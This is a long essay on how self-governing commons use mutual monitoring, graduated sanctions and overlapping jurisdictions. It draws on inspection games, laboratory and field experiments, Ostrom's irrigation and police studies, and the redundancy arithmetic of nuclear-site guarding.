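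An experiment in rural Colombia fits the idea that monitoring works partly by informing other people. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis asked villagers to decide how much time to spend harvesting from an imaginary forest. After the opening rounds, players in five villages could talk face to face. Players in five others received an outside rule that limited each of them to the best amount for the group. They had a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round, and the other players never saw the penalty, so the group did not learn who was complying. The villagers with the rule harvested more than those who could talk. The two sets of villages also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot show how much the secrecy mattered.

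### The thief and the watcher

A simple inspection game shows how these motives interact. One farmer decides whether to steal water, and at the same time another decides whether to watch. A thief gains *b* if nobody is watching and loses *f* if somebody is. Watching lowers the watcher's payoff by *c*, and catching a thief raises it by *r*. The table gives the first farmer's payoff, then the second's.

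| | Second farmer watches | Second farmer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **First farmer steals** | −*f*, *r* − *c* | *b*, 0 |
| **First farmer obeys** | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |

The standard prediction is that if *r* is smaller than *c*, watching is never worthwhile for the watcher, so nobody watches and the first farmer steals. Suppose that a catch is worth 20 to a village of 50 people and that watching costs 1. The village would gain 19, but the watcher's share of the 20 is only 0.4, so the watcher stays at home. A payment of 5 to whoever makes the catch would make watching worthwhile.

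When *r* is larger than *c*, neither constant theft nor perfect honesty can last. If the first farmer always stole, the second would always watch, and stealing would no longer be worthwhile. If the first always obeyed, the second would stop watching, and stealing would become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the first steals some of the time and the second watches some of the time, at rates that leave neither with anything to gain by changing. If theft occurs with probability *s*, watching yields *sr* − *c* on average, so the second farmer is indifferent when *s* = *c*/*r*. If watching occurs with probability *w*, a thief's expected gain, (1 − *w*)*b*, equals the expected loss, *wf*, when *w* = *b*/(*b* + *f*).

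The rate of theft therefore depends only on the watcher's costs and rewards, and the rate of watching depends only on the thief's. The table starts with *b* = 4, *f* = 1, *c* = 1 and *r* = 5, then changes one number at a time.

| | Theft | Watching | Theft that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Thief's loss *f* raised to 12 | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Cost of watching *c* cut to 0.25 | 5% | 80% | 1% |

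In the game, raising the thief's loss from 1 to 12 doesn't reduce theft, because the watcher responds by watching less until stealing is as tempting as before. The share of turns with an unseen theft rises from 4 to 15 per cent. Making it easier to watch cuts theft to a quarter. Tang and Ostrom point out that, outside the game, officials may also use the threat of heavy fines to extract bribes.

This result depends on the guard being free to patrol less. Suppose a guard patrols half the time whatever happens. Stealing then gains 1.5 on average with the low penalty and loses 4 with the high one, so the high penalty stops theft. So it matters whether anyone can make the guard patrol. If farmers dismiss a guard whenever they discover a theft the guard missed, and the job is worth 15, a catch is in effect worth 20 to the guard instead of 5. Theft then falls to 1 in 20, even with the low penalty.

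The private value of information has a similar effect. If learning about the neighbours' behaviour is worth 0.75 to a farmer, watching leaves the farmer only 0.25 worse off, and theft again falls to 5 per cent. If it is worth more than 1, the farmer always watches and nobody steals. This would probably not last, because a farmer who has seen only honesty for years has little left to learn and may stop watching. A group that relied on curiosity alone would then become easier to cheat as its members came to trust one another.

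Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom published a fuller model of irrigation in 1991, in which irrigators choose both whether to steal and whether to watch for theft by others. In the game above, two different people make these choices. According to Ostrom's summary, the model does not reduce to any simple game and has no single equilibrium. The amounts of theft and watching depend on the four quantities above and the number of irrigators.

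Theft can become more common as the number of potential watchers grows, because each can leave the job to the others. If several farmers are waiting and each gains 5 from a catch, whoever makes it, the starting values still require someone to be watching 80 per cent of the time to keep the thief indifferent. But each farmer now gains from watching only when no one else is doing it, so theft has to be more common before watching is worthwhile. With two waiting farmers, each does not watch with probability √0.2, or about 0.45, and theft occurs with probability 0.2/0.45, also about 45 per cent. With ten farmers, the probability of theft rises to 85 per cent. A reward that goes only to the person who makes the catch, such as the accuser's third of the fine in Castellón, largely removes this problem.

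### When one breach is too many

In the simple game, some theft always remains. Neighbours can tolerate this if a stolen turn deprives them of a few hours of water, but the Japanese village of Shiwa could not tolerate it during a severe drought. Farmers at the downstream end of the irrigation system could save their crops by altering the dikes, and the guards were downstream farmers themselves. A single breach could harm the others so much that, in Ostrom's view, the village needed complete compliance. All the adult men therefore patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another, until the emergency ended.

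The game suggests why ordinary self-interest would not have been enough. A drought raises *b*, the gain from stealing, which increases watching but does not change how often people try to steal. If *b* rose from 4 to 99, someone would be watching 99 per cent of the time, but there would still be a 20 per cent chance of an attempted theft each night. Over ten nights, the chance of at least one attempt would be 89 per cent, and catching the thief would not recover the water.

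Once the men patrolled together, they no longer decided each night whether watching was worth it. Others would notice if a man stayed at home, and a man on the dike knew that someone was always looking, so stealing would certainly lose him *f*. The drawback was that every household lost sleep, including the honest ones. A village can do this during a drought, but it would be hard to keep up for years.

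Groundwater is harder to watch than a dike. Endo studied the Kabu-ido system, under which Japanese villages limited their own number of wells. The villages kept wells under lock and key, held people jointly responsible, and banned indoor wells, which made unauthorised wells easier to detect. But Endo counted the wells in the villages' expenditure records and found that the limits had not always held. Sudden droughts and the nature of groundwater made them harder to keep.

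### Survivors and trials

Valencia and the Japanese villages are in the literature because their institutions lasted, so they cannot show how often mutual monitoring fails. Nepal allows a broader comparison because farmers run some of its irrigation systems and the government runs others. After allowing for environmental differences, Wai Fung Lam found that the farmer-run systems did significantly better on physical condition, water delivery to the farmers at the far end, and crop production. Later work extended the data to 229 systems and confirmed the result. Farmers who run their own systems hold meetings, make their own agreements, appoint monitors and punish offenders.

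However, nobody randomly assigned these systems to farmers or officials. Farmers may have organised themselves where people already trusted one another, and their failed systems may have disappeared before anyone could study them. The government may have taken on the difficult sites. Lam could adjust only for measured differences, which did not include all of these. The comparison also reflects everything that farmers do differently, not only monitoring.

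Research on forests isolates the effect of monitoring a little better. Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom studied 178 groups of forest users and found that groups that monitored more had denser forests. The pattern held when they accounted for how formally each group was organised, how much its members depended on the forest, and how strong their social ties were. But people may also monitor a forest more when it is in better condition, because they have more to protect.

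Researchers can deal with this problem in field trials by choosing at random which communities start monitoring. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports trials of this kind in six countries, where 400 communities received a monitoring programme and 347 did not.

| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with programme | Communities without |
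|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

The programmes trained local monitors and paid them to report on the resource for 12 to 15 months. Citizens received the findings through posters, leaflets or meetings. In most of the countries, the reports also went to a body that managed the resource. The researchers then measured forest loss, water use or pollution, and surveyed residents in both sets of communities.

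Taking the six countries together, Slough and colleagues found that monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased users' satisfaction and knowledge. Purohit, in a policy brief with the same title, adds that the largest effects came where overuse was most serious. Monitoring had no consistent effect on "stewardship", which covers people's disapproval of harmful behaviour and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, and the researchers attribute the difference to the institutions each country already had.

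The estimates for single countries are rough. A simple comparison of 39 communities with 37, as in Peru, has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.45 standard deviations either way. Pooling all 747 communities reduces this to about 0.15, if the true effect is similar everywhere. Data on the communities from before the trial can narrow these margins, but a modest effect would still be easy to miss in one country. In Brazil, some of the communities with monitoring also received conservation planning, and in Uganda some also received text-message reminders, so the results in those two countries do not come from monitoring alone.

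Brazil was also the one country where communities did not fully take up the programme. In the other five, at least 80 per cent of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter of the year. In Brazil, far fewer did, and the number fell as the year went on. Purohit suggests that this was because the organisations running the programme had less of a local presence and the monitoring instruments could not be used in every community. Both would have made watching harder or less rewarding, which increases theft in the inspection game.

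These trials are the best evidence that monitoring itself makes a difference, and that outsiders can introduce it. They are a weaker test of Ostrom's explanation, because the organisers trained and paid the monitors, whereas the irrigators and villagers she studied had to find their own reasons to watch. A year is also too short to tell whether people would have kept monitoring once the payments stopped.

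## Graduated sanctions and who pays for punishment

When a monitor catches somebody breaking a rule, the group still has to choose a penalty and make the offender bear it. In the long-lived commons that Elinor Ostrom studied, the first penalty was usually small. Castellón's rules allowed high fines, but farmers actually paid a few pennies at most, even though the syndic kept two-thirds of each fine. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

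Fines this small could hardly have deterred anyone by themselves. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, accepts that a first penalty may be too low to affect whether breaking the rule is worthwhile. She regards it mainly as information. Irrigators caught taking water out of turn learn that somebody is watching and that their neighbours would probably get caught too, which reassures those who obey only if others do. Offenders can also infer from the size of the fine that their neighbours see the offence as a lapse and still trust them.

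Someone who normally keeps the rules but breaks one to save a crop may resent a heavy fine and keep the rules less willingly afterwards. The people setting the fine also have a selfish reason to be lenient, since they may face the same emergency next year.

An experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach gives some support to the point about resentment. An investor could send up to 10 units of money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled the amount, and the investor said how much the trustee should return. In one version, the investor could threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less. Trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened the fine but chose not to, and the least when the investor threatened it and asked for a lot. However, these investors used the fine for their own profit, whereas a village fine enforces a rule that the offender may have helped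 to write.

The Castellón records also suggest that most offenders did not need a heavy penalty. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared only once. Of the rest, 41 per cent appeared twice and 12 per cent more than five times. Only about four in every 100 offenders were therefore persistent, and a fine harsh enough to stop them would have fallen mostly on the other 96.

Penalties rise for persistent offenders. In the Japanese villages, the lowest penalty was the sake that detectives demanded. The village also took the illegal harvest, and it could hold the offender's tools and horse until the owner paid a fine. The last penalties were ostracism and banishment.

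### What the ladder takes for granted

Suppose a stolen turn of water is worth 4 to a farmer in a normal week and 20 to one whose crop is dying. Guards catch every thief, and the penalty is 1 for a first offence, 5 for a second and 25 for a third.

| | Penalty | Thief's net gain in a normal week | Thief's net gain with a dying crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offence | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| Second offence | 5 | −1 | 15 |
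| Third offence | 25 | −21 | −5 |

The ordinary thief gains from one theft and then stops, while the desperate farmer can save two crops. On these figures, a flat fine of 5 would work better, because it would deter the ordinary thief and still let the desperate farmer take the water. The ladder's advantage comes from two facts the table leaves out. People open the wrong gate by mistake, and a fine of 5 for an honest mistake is likely to cause resentment. Villagers also seldom know what a theft was worth to the thief. They can learn more from a person's record than from one offence, so it makes sense to save the heavy penalties for repeat offenders.

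This reasoning depends on people continuing to deal with one another. A farmer who is leaving the district next month faces only the first penalty, and gains 3 by stealing. It also depends on the group being able to survive first offences, because the ladder punishes them only lightly, and the heavier penalties come too late if the damage can't be undone. Castellón could absorb occasional thefts, but Shiwa could not withstand even one breach of its dikes during the drought.

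The group must also be able to carry out the final sanction. An offender pays a small fine partly because refusing it would bring a larger one, and refusing that would eventually bring banishment. Suppose the villagers cannot banish a landowner because he controls the head of the canal. He can then refuse the penalty just below banishment, since nothing worse follows, and by the same reasoning every smaller one. He may still choose to pay the small fines to keep his neighbours' goodwill, but the group cannot force him to.

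### Who bears the cost of a penalty

Punishment is as prone to second-order free-riding as monitoring is, because punishing someone takes effort and can start a quarrel. In a standard laboratory game used to study this problem, four people receive 20 units each and decide how much to pay into a common project. Each unit paid in returns 0.4 to every member, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A person who keeps all 20 units ends up 12 units better off than if they had contributed them.

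Suppose each player can now spend 1 unit to remove 3 from another player. To cancel the free-rider's gain of 12, the other three must spend 4 units between them. If the free-rider then contributes everything in the next round, each of the others receives an extra 8 units, so even a player who paid all 4 has a net gain. But each would gain more if someone else paid. If the players will never meet again, a player who pays for the whole punishment loses 4 units.

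There are three main remedies. One is to reward punishers, as Castellón did by giving accusers a third of the fine. When offenders pay for the reward, nobody else has to, but that income falls as people start to obey. Another is to punish people who fail to punish. This raises the same problem again, because somebody has to take on the burden of that punishment too. The third is for the group to collect money for enforcement before anyone has broken a rule.

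### Hobbes in the laboratory

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested Hobbes's claim that agreements are only words unless someone has the power to enforce them. In its main design, each of eight people divided 25 tokens between a safe market, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared one. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared market, that market paid out a total of 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, divided in proportion to the tokens each person had put in.

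The group's gain over the safe market is therefore 18*X* − 0.25*X*², which is largest when *X* is 36. But people who consider only their own earnings will keep adding tokens until the total reaches 64, where the gain is about 40 per cent of the maximum. The table shows the results when groups could talk, fine one another, or do both.

| What the group could do | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
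| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% before the cost of the fines, which wiped out the improvement |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after costs |
| Talk and adopt their own system of fines | 93%, or 90% after costs |

Players paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents. A group of purely selfish people would never pay it, but these players often did, mostly to punish those who had invested heavily in the shared market. A few players who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" by fining people who had invested little, guessing that these people had fined them. Even before the costs of fining were subtracted, groups that could fine but not talk did only about as well as the theory predicts for selfish people who cannot fine anyone.

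Groups that could only talk did much better. They agreed on a limit, and if total investment exceeded it, they scolded the unknown culprit. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Scolding often got the culprit to comply again, and it cost the speaker nothing. Players broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time.

Ostrom reports in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* that the groups that adopted their own fines achieved the highest returns in this series of experiments. But this part of the study had only six groups, all of experienced players, and each group chose whether to have fines. The four that adopted them broke their agreements 4 per cent of the time, while the two that did not broke theirs 42 per cent of the time and made 56 per cent of the maximum gain. The fines may have caused the difference, or the groups that could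 agree on fines may already have been more cooperative.

*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports a later experiment in a similar setting. Talking increased cooperation, but letting players punish one another did not, whether or not they could also talk. In both experiments, fines achieved little without an agreement, but the results differ on whether fines help once people have one. I would put more weight on the agreement than on the fines.

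An agreement is of limited use if some users are outside it. Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker repeated the game with only six of the eight players allowed to talk. When the other two could invest as they liked, the six reached an agreement 31 per cent of the time and broke it half the time. The gain was 6 per cent of the maximum. The six could blame the outsiders whenever total investment was too high, so cheats among the six were hard to identify. When the experimenters instead required each outsider to invest between 4 and 12 tokens, the gain rose to 80 per cent. A group with no superior may therefore be able to leave some users out of its agreement if something else limits the damage those users can do.

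### Punishing strangers and punishing cooperators

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter argued that people will punish even at a loss. In an experiment they published in 2000, groups of four played the common-project game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together, while others got new members each round. Average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 per cent of what the players had when punishment was allowed, but fell to very low levels when it wasn't. The cost of punishing left players worse off in the early rounds, but they were better off towards the end, when they needed to punish less.

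In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a stricter test, in which 240 students never met the same person twice. Nobody could gain by reforming a free-rider, because only strangers would benefit. Even so, 84 per cent of the students paid to punish somebody at least once in six rounds. Fehr and Gächter attributed this mostly to anger. If they are right, second-order free-riding is a smaller obstacle than the theory implies, because some people will punish without any reward.

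However, these experiments made punishing much easier than it would be in a group with no superior. The experimenters were in effect an apex authority. They deducted the fine, so the person punished could not refuse to pay, and they protected punishers by keeping them anonymous. The players also had no agreed rule about who deserved punishment. *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* points out that the ability to punish is not an institution in Ostrom's sense unless shared rules guide its use.

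People may also punish the wrong person. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds with punishment. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, and in several cities they did this almost as heavily as they punished free-riders. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

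This "antisocial punishment" was more common in societies with a weaker rule of law and weaker disapproval of things like tax evasion. Some of it was probably revenge for earlier fines. The comparison across cities doesn't show what caused the difference. But punishment seems to work best where people already respect the law, which is discouraging for groups that hope to use mutual punishment instead of law. In a group of rivals, a member could also punish a competitor simply to weaken them. Valencia's water court guarded against this by letting farmers accuse their neighbours but not set the penalty.

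### A fund for punishment

Karl Sigmund and colleagues (2010) used a mathematical model to compare punishment by individuals with punishment through a fund that people pay into beforehand. Players in the model could take part in a joint project or stay out of it, and they tended to copy whoever was earning more. Some of those who took part punished free-riders themselves, while others paid into the fund.

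A disadvantage of the fund is that people must pay for it even when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose ten villagers each pay 1 per season into a fund, while punishing an offence individually would cost 4. The fund always costs 10 a season, so it is cheaper only if there are at least three offences. This is why individual punishers in the model did better than people who paid into a fund, as long as neither group punished second-order free-riders.

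The result reversed when they did. If nobody is breaking the rules, villagers who would never punish anyone look and earn the same as those who would. The unwilling can therefore spread unnoticed, until a free-rider appears and too few people are prepared to act. With a fund, they are obvious straight away because they haven't paid. The fund's supporters could punish non-payers before any offence, which made cooperation more stable, though players earned less on average.

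I think this is the most useful of the three remedies for a group with no superior. In the model, the fund punishes offenders automatically, but a real fund needs somebody to hold the money and decide when to use it. If one person does both, the members have created a new overseer. To avoid this, they could elect several people for short terms, or let one body hold the money and another decide the cases. Mutual insurers, which collect premiums in advance and can expel members, already run such funds.

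All these remedies assume that the group can identify the offender. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) reports an experiment in which players saw the group's total contribution accurately but got only unreliable signals about each person's. They could commit in advance to penalizing the whole group if the total fell short of a target. This produced more cooperation than punishing individuals or having no punishment. But collective punishment also penalizes honest members for other people's offences, as happened to Japanese households under the shogunate's system of joint responsibility.

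### How the principles held up

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies and 77 separate cases. Ostrom cited this review of her principles in her Nobel lecture, before it appeared as a journal article. Cox and his colleagues coded the cases and, for each principle, compared those where it was present with those where it was absent. They split the fourth principle in two because a group can have monitors who do not answer to it.

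| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Cases that fit, for each one that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Penalties are graduated | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |

In the review, a case fits a principle if the group followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. By this measure, accountable monitors had the best record of any principle. Graduated sanctions did noticeably worse, although 65 per cent of the groups with them succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of those without them. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

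Only 36 of the 77 cases had enough information to assess both the penalties and the outcome. More importantly, groups without graduated sanctions could have had harsh penalties or none at all, so the comparison supports rising penalties over having no such system, but it does not isolate the benefit of starting low. Outcomes may also influence penalties. In a study of 95 forests in India, Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that villages with guards tended to have forests in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards and impose more fines when a forest is in trouble.

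Written rules for graduated penalties may also have little effect in practice. Rucha Ghate and Harini Nagendra studied three communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had such rules. Only one enforced them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest well. Frances Cleaver, by contrast, found villagers in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe who preferred to spend time reaching consensus over water and made little use of sanctions. They already cooperated through family ties, shared labour, churches and savings clubs. People with such ties have a lot to lose from a neighbour's disapproval, so offenders could still suffer without formal penalties.

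Historical research has since cast more doubt on the fifth principle. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) drew on records of European commons covering several centuries. It found that commoners who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions, and used them mainly to protect their most vulnerable resources. Graduated sanctions seemed less important than Ostrom had suggested, and commoners reserved them mostly for immediate threats. *Survival without sanctioning*, a study of eight Dutch commons, found that the longer a common lasted, the less effort its rule-makers put into creating sanctions. Some rules had no penalty.

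This seriously challenges the idea that long-lived commons need elaborate penalties, but it is perhaps less of a problem for Ostrom's account of why people obey, because she expected groups to need fewer costly sanctions as shared norms developed. Written rules can also be a poor guide to what people did. In Castellón, actual fines differed from those the rules authorised. Some penalties may also have gone unrecorded, such as when a detective settled an offence over sake.

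More recent work still supports the principles in general. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a scoping review, links them to findings in psychology and stresses that commoners need to know one another and communicate. *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* applied them to five much larger cases, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the convention on Atlantic tuna. It found support for monitoring and sanctions, but only moderate or weak support for some of the other principles. The members of these two treaties are sovereign states that cannot banish one another, so they are closer than any village to a group with no authority above it.

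## Overlapping jurisdictions, backup and shared points of failure

Monitors miss things, and courts and councils sometimes fail to act on what monitors report. If only one body protects a rule, nothing protects it when that body fails. Vincent Ostrom wanted jurisdictions to overlap so that a person who got no remedy from one authority could try another. Overlap should also let everyone compare the authorities' performance and keep some safeguard working when another breaks down.

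In the 1972 paper, Vincent Ostrom accepted that rivalry between public agencies can do harm, and that agencies that cooperate may collude to raid the public treasury. But he thought a monopoly agency would be harder to correct. American reformers saw overlapping agencies as wasteful. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues spent much of the 1970s testing that view on police departments.

### Small police forces and large ones

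The case for merging police departments was reasonable. Reformers expected a large force to cost less per resident, coordinate its officers better, and afford proper training, laboratories and careers. Elinor Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker (1974), in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, list further worries about small forces. Officers might know the residents too well to enforce the law evenly, and a poor community that ran its own police might lose its claim on the wider city's wealth.

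Indianapolis was a good place to test this because it merged with the surrounding county in 1970, but some of the county's towns stayed out and kept their own police. The researchers matched these towns with adjacent city neighbourhoods whose residents were also mostly white and middle-class. They asked residents what the police had done, such as whether officers had stopped them and how they had behaved, because official crime reports tend to make the departments that write them look good. Residents of the towns were more satisfied. McGinnis (2014), in *Reflections on Fifty Papers from the Ostrom Workshop*, attributes the difference to the size of the forces. That is probably too confident, since towns that already liked their services had more reason to stay out of the merger.

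Ostrom and Whitaker then compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor black villages outside Chicago, with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, while Chicago spent over $500,000 policing each neighbourhood. Part-time village officers earned $1.60 an hour, and one lieutenant usually drove his own car on duty to save money. Chicago gave its cadets 31 weeks of training.

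| What residents reported or believed | Villages | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrived within five minutes | 60% | 48% |
| Police treated them fairly when stopping them | 77% | 70% |
| Local police do not take bribes | 37% | 21% |
| Local police treat everyone equally under the law | 46% | 18% |
| People can get redress if the police mistreat them | 67% | 66% |
| Local police have the right to take any action necessary | 61% | 38% |

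Ostrom and Whitaker found no measure of police service on which Chicago did better than the villages. The villages' low spending is a little misleading, however, because the county sheriff did their detective and laboratory work. The villages could run tiny forces partly because the sheriff's larger force also had jurisdiction there.

In St Louis, where the researchers could compare many more departments, medium-sized forces had some advantages over the smallest, and the largest never scored highest. A 1995 repeat of the Indianapolis study again favoured the small forces. The main challenge came from W. E. Lyons and David Lowery, who compared Louisville, with its many local governments, to Lexington, which had merged its own. They found no consistent difference in satisfaction, and Louisville's residents knew little about their services. McGinnis, a former director of the Ostroms' research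 centre, replies that Lyons and Lowery looked at a wide range of services, not only the police. This is a fair point about satisfaction, but the residents' ignorance is a particular problem for overlap, because people can't appeal to a second authority if they don't know it exists.

### Many forces, little duplication

If overlapping police jurisdictions are wasteful, agencies should be duplicating each other's work. *Policing Metropolitan America*, by Elinor Ostrom, Roger Parks and Gordon Whitaker (1977), looked for such duplication in 80 small and medium-sized metropolitan areas with 1,454 police agencies between them. One area had two agencies and another had 91. The study counted a service as duplicated if two or more agencies supplied it to the same residents without dividing or coordinating the work.

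By this definition, 42 of the 80 areas had no duplicate patrols. A town's officers might patrol from eight in the morning until midnight, when the county sheriff took over. State police often kept to the freeways and campus police to the campus. In murder investigations, local officers who knew the neighbourhood worked with specialists from the county or state. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across boundaries. Duplication was sometimes useful, as when a department could choose between two crime laboratories.

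Small departments also put a larger share of their officers on patrol. At ten in the evening, the median department with five to ten officers had fewer than 2,400 residents for each officer on patrol, compared with more than 4,200 in departments with over 150 officers. The researchers warned that nobody had yet shown what the extra patrols achieved.

These findings had some influence on official opinion. ACIR's *The Organization of Local Public Economies* (1987), a report by the federal commission on relations between levels of government, rejected the usual case for consolidation. It also said an area can have too many governments, because each one takes time and effort to run and to coordinate with the others.

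The police study is a good answer to the charge that overlapping jurisdictions are wasteful, but it weakens the case that they provide backup. Backup requires one body to do something that another already does, and the police agencies had mostly avoided this. If the sheriff patrols only after midnight, for example, there is no second patrol to notice what a town officer ignores at noon. Using overlap to restrain power therefore means paying for some duplication.

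### Good service and restrained power

The police studies are also weak evidence about restraint because they mostly compare small forces with large ones and don't test whether having a second authority to turn to makes a difference. The villages' better ratings may come from having officers and officials nearby, which can make a force more responsive without giving anyone the power to stop it.

Some answers do concern abuse of power. Village residents were much more likely to think the police treated everyone equally, and somewhat more likely to think officers refused bribes. But on the measure most relevant here, whether residents believed they could get redress for mistreatment, the two places were about equal. The difference in fair treatment during stops is too small to mean much, since only 35 village residents answered that question.

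The last row of the table shows the problem most clearly. Ostrom and Whitaker counted agreement that the police may take "any action necessary" as a favourable rating. Such agreement may well be a sign of trust in the service, but it is alarming as a view about how far officials should be able to go. A popular police force can be harder to restrain than an unpopular one because fewer people want to check it.

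Overlapping police forces can also undermine one another. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing was generally ineffective when departments later adopted it widely, and attributes this to strategic interactions among federal, state and local forces. On this account, a local force may lose good practices through its dealings with larger forces.

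### The arithmetic of backup

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication more directly in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight on which the rudder malfunctioned and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane to compensate. Landau argued that public agencies need spare capacity for the same reason. An organisation without duplication works only when every part works, whereas a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its parts. He saw the divided and overlapping powers in the American constitution as a system of this kind.

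Suppose each of *n* monitors catches a violation with probability *p*, and they fail independently. The chance that they all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five independent monitors that each catch half of all violations will together catch about 97 per cent of them.

Now suppose that in 20 per cent of cases a single event blinds all the monitors at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The monitors can catch a violation only in the other 80 per cent of cases, so the detection rate for five monitors falls to 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78 per cent, and adding more monitors can never raise it above 80 per cent. The table also shows how often at least one monitor raises a false alarm, if each does so independently in 5 per cent of cases without a violation.

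| Monitors | Violations caught if failures are independent | Violations caught if one event blinds all in 20% of cases | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 70% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 78% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 40% |

Three fully independent monitors do better than any number that share the weakness. Going from five monitors to ten raises detection by only about two percentage points and nearly doubles the rate of false alarms. Reducing the chance of the common failure from 20 to 10 per cent raises detection from 78 to 87 per cent without any new monitors.

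False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose that one case in 100 is a real violation and that no shared failure disables all the monitors. With five monitors, only about one in 24 of the cases that raise an alarm is a real violation, and people will soon stop taking alarms seriously. The group could instead act only when at least two monitors raise an alarm. False alarms would fall from 23 per cent of innocent cases to about 2 per cent, and about one alarm in four would be genuine, but the monitors would catch only 81 per cent of violations instead of 97. Vetoes involve the same trade-off, because if any of five bodies can block an action, they will also block many harmless ones.

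Someone must also act on what the monitors detect. If all five monitors report to one office, and it acts on half of the genuine reports, then 78 per cent of violations are caught but only 39 per cent are stopped. A second, equally reliable office that can act independently would raise the share stopped to 58 per cent. If there is only one office, anyone who captures it makes all five monitors useless, however independent they are of each other.

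The calculation also understates the risk because it treats the 20 per cent as bad luck, like a storm that causes a blackout. Someone trying to seize power will look for whatever the monitors have in common and attack that, so the common failure will probably be most likely when it does the most damage.

### When more guards make a place less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan responded with *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which warns that adding guards could backfire. Leaders have a reason to add them after a disaster even if they don't know its cause, because they need to be seen to act.

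Sagan gave three reasons why extra safeguards can reduce safety, and *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later tested them in a simulation. One is that an added part can make the other parts fail, as well as fail along with them. An aircraft with four engines is less likely to lose all its power than one with two, but more likely to have an engine fire that brings the plane down. Similarly, adding guards at a nuclear site raises the chance that one of them works for thieves.

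Sagan also warned of "social shirking", in which people do less because they assume somebody else will do the job. The farmers waiting beside a canal face the same temptation. His last reason was overcompensation, in which people take bigger risks because they believe the backup will save them.

Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Guards can therefore be a threat, but it doesn't follow that sites would be safer with fewer of them, because nobody knows how many thefts the guards prevented.

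In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. Security improves at first, then gets worse before it reaches the level they want. More guards mean more chances for terrorists to recruit one, and the managers react to each decline by hiring again. Shirking makes this worse, and overcompensation makes the system more vulnerable to a decline but does not cause one. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the site's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. A site that hired supervisors along with guards might avoid the problem.

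Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, made a related objection in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. A larger force can require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe, but a very small force may not have enough staff to do this. Suppose each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A force of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one corrupt guard. If the same guards work in 50 fixed pairs, the chance that at least one pair consists of two corrupt guards is about 0.5 per cent. This advantage shrinks if corrupt guards can recruit their partners or arrange to work together.

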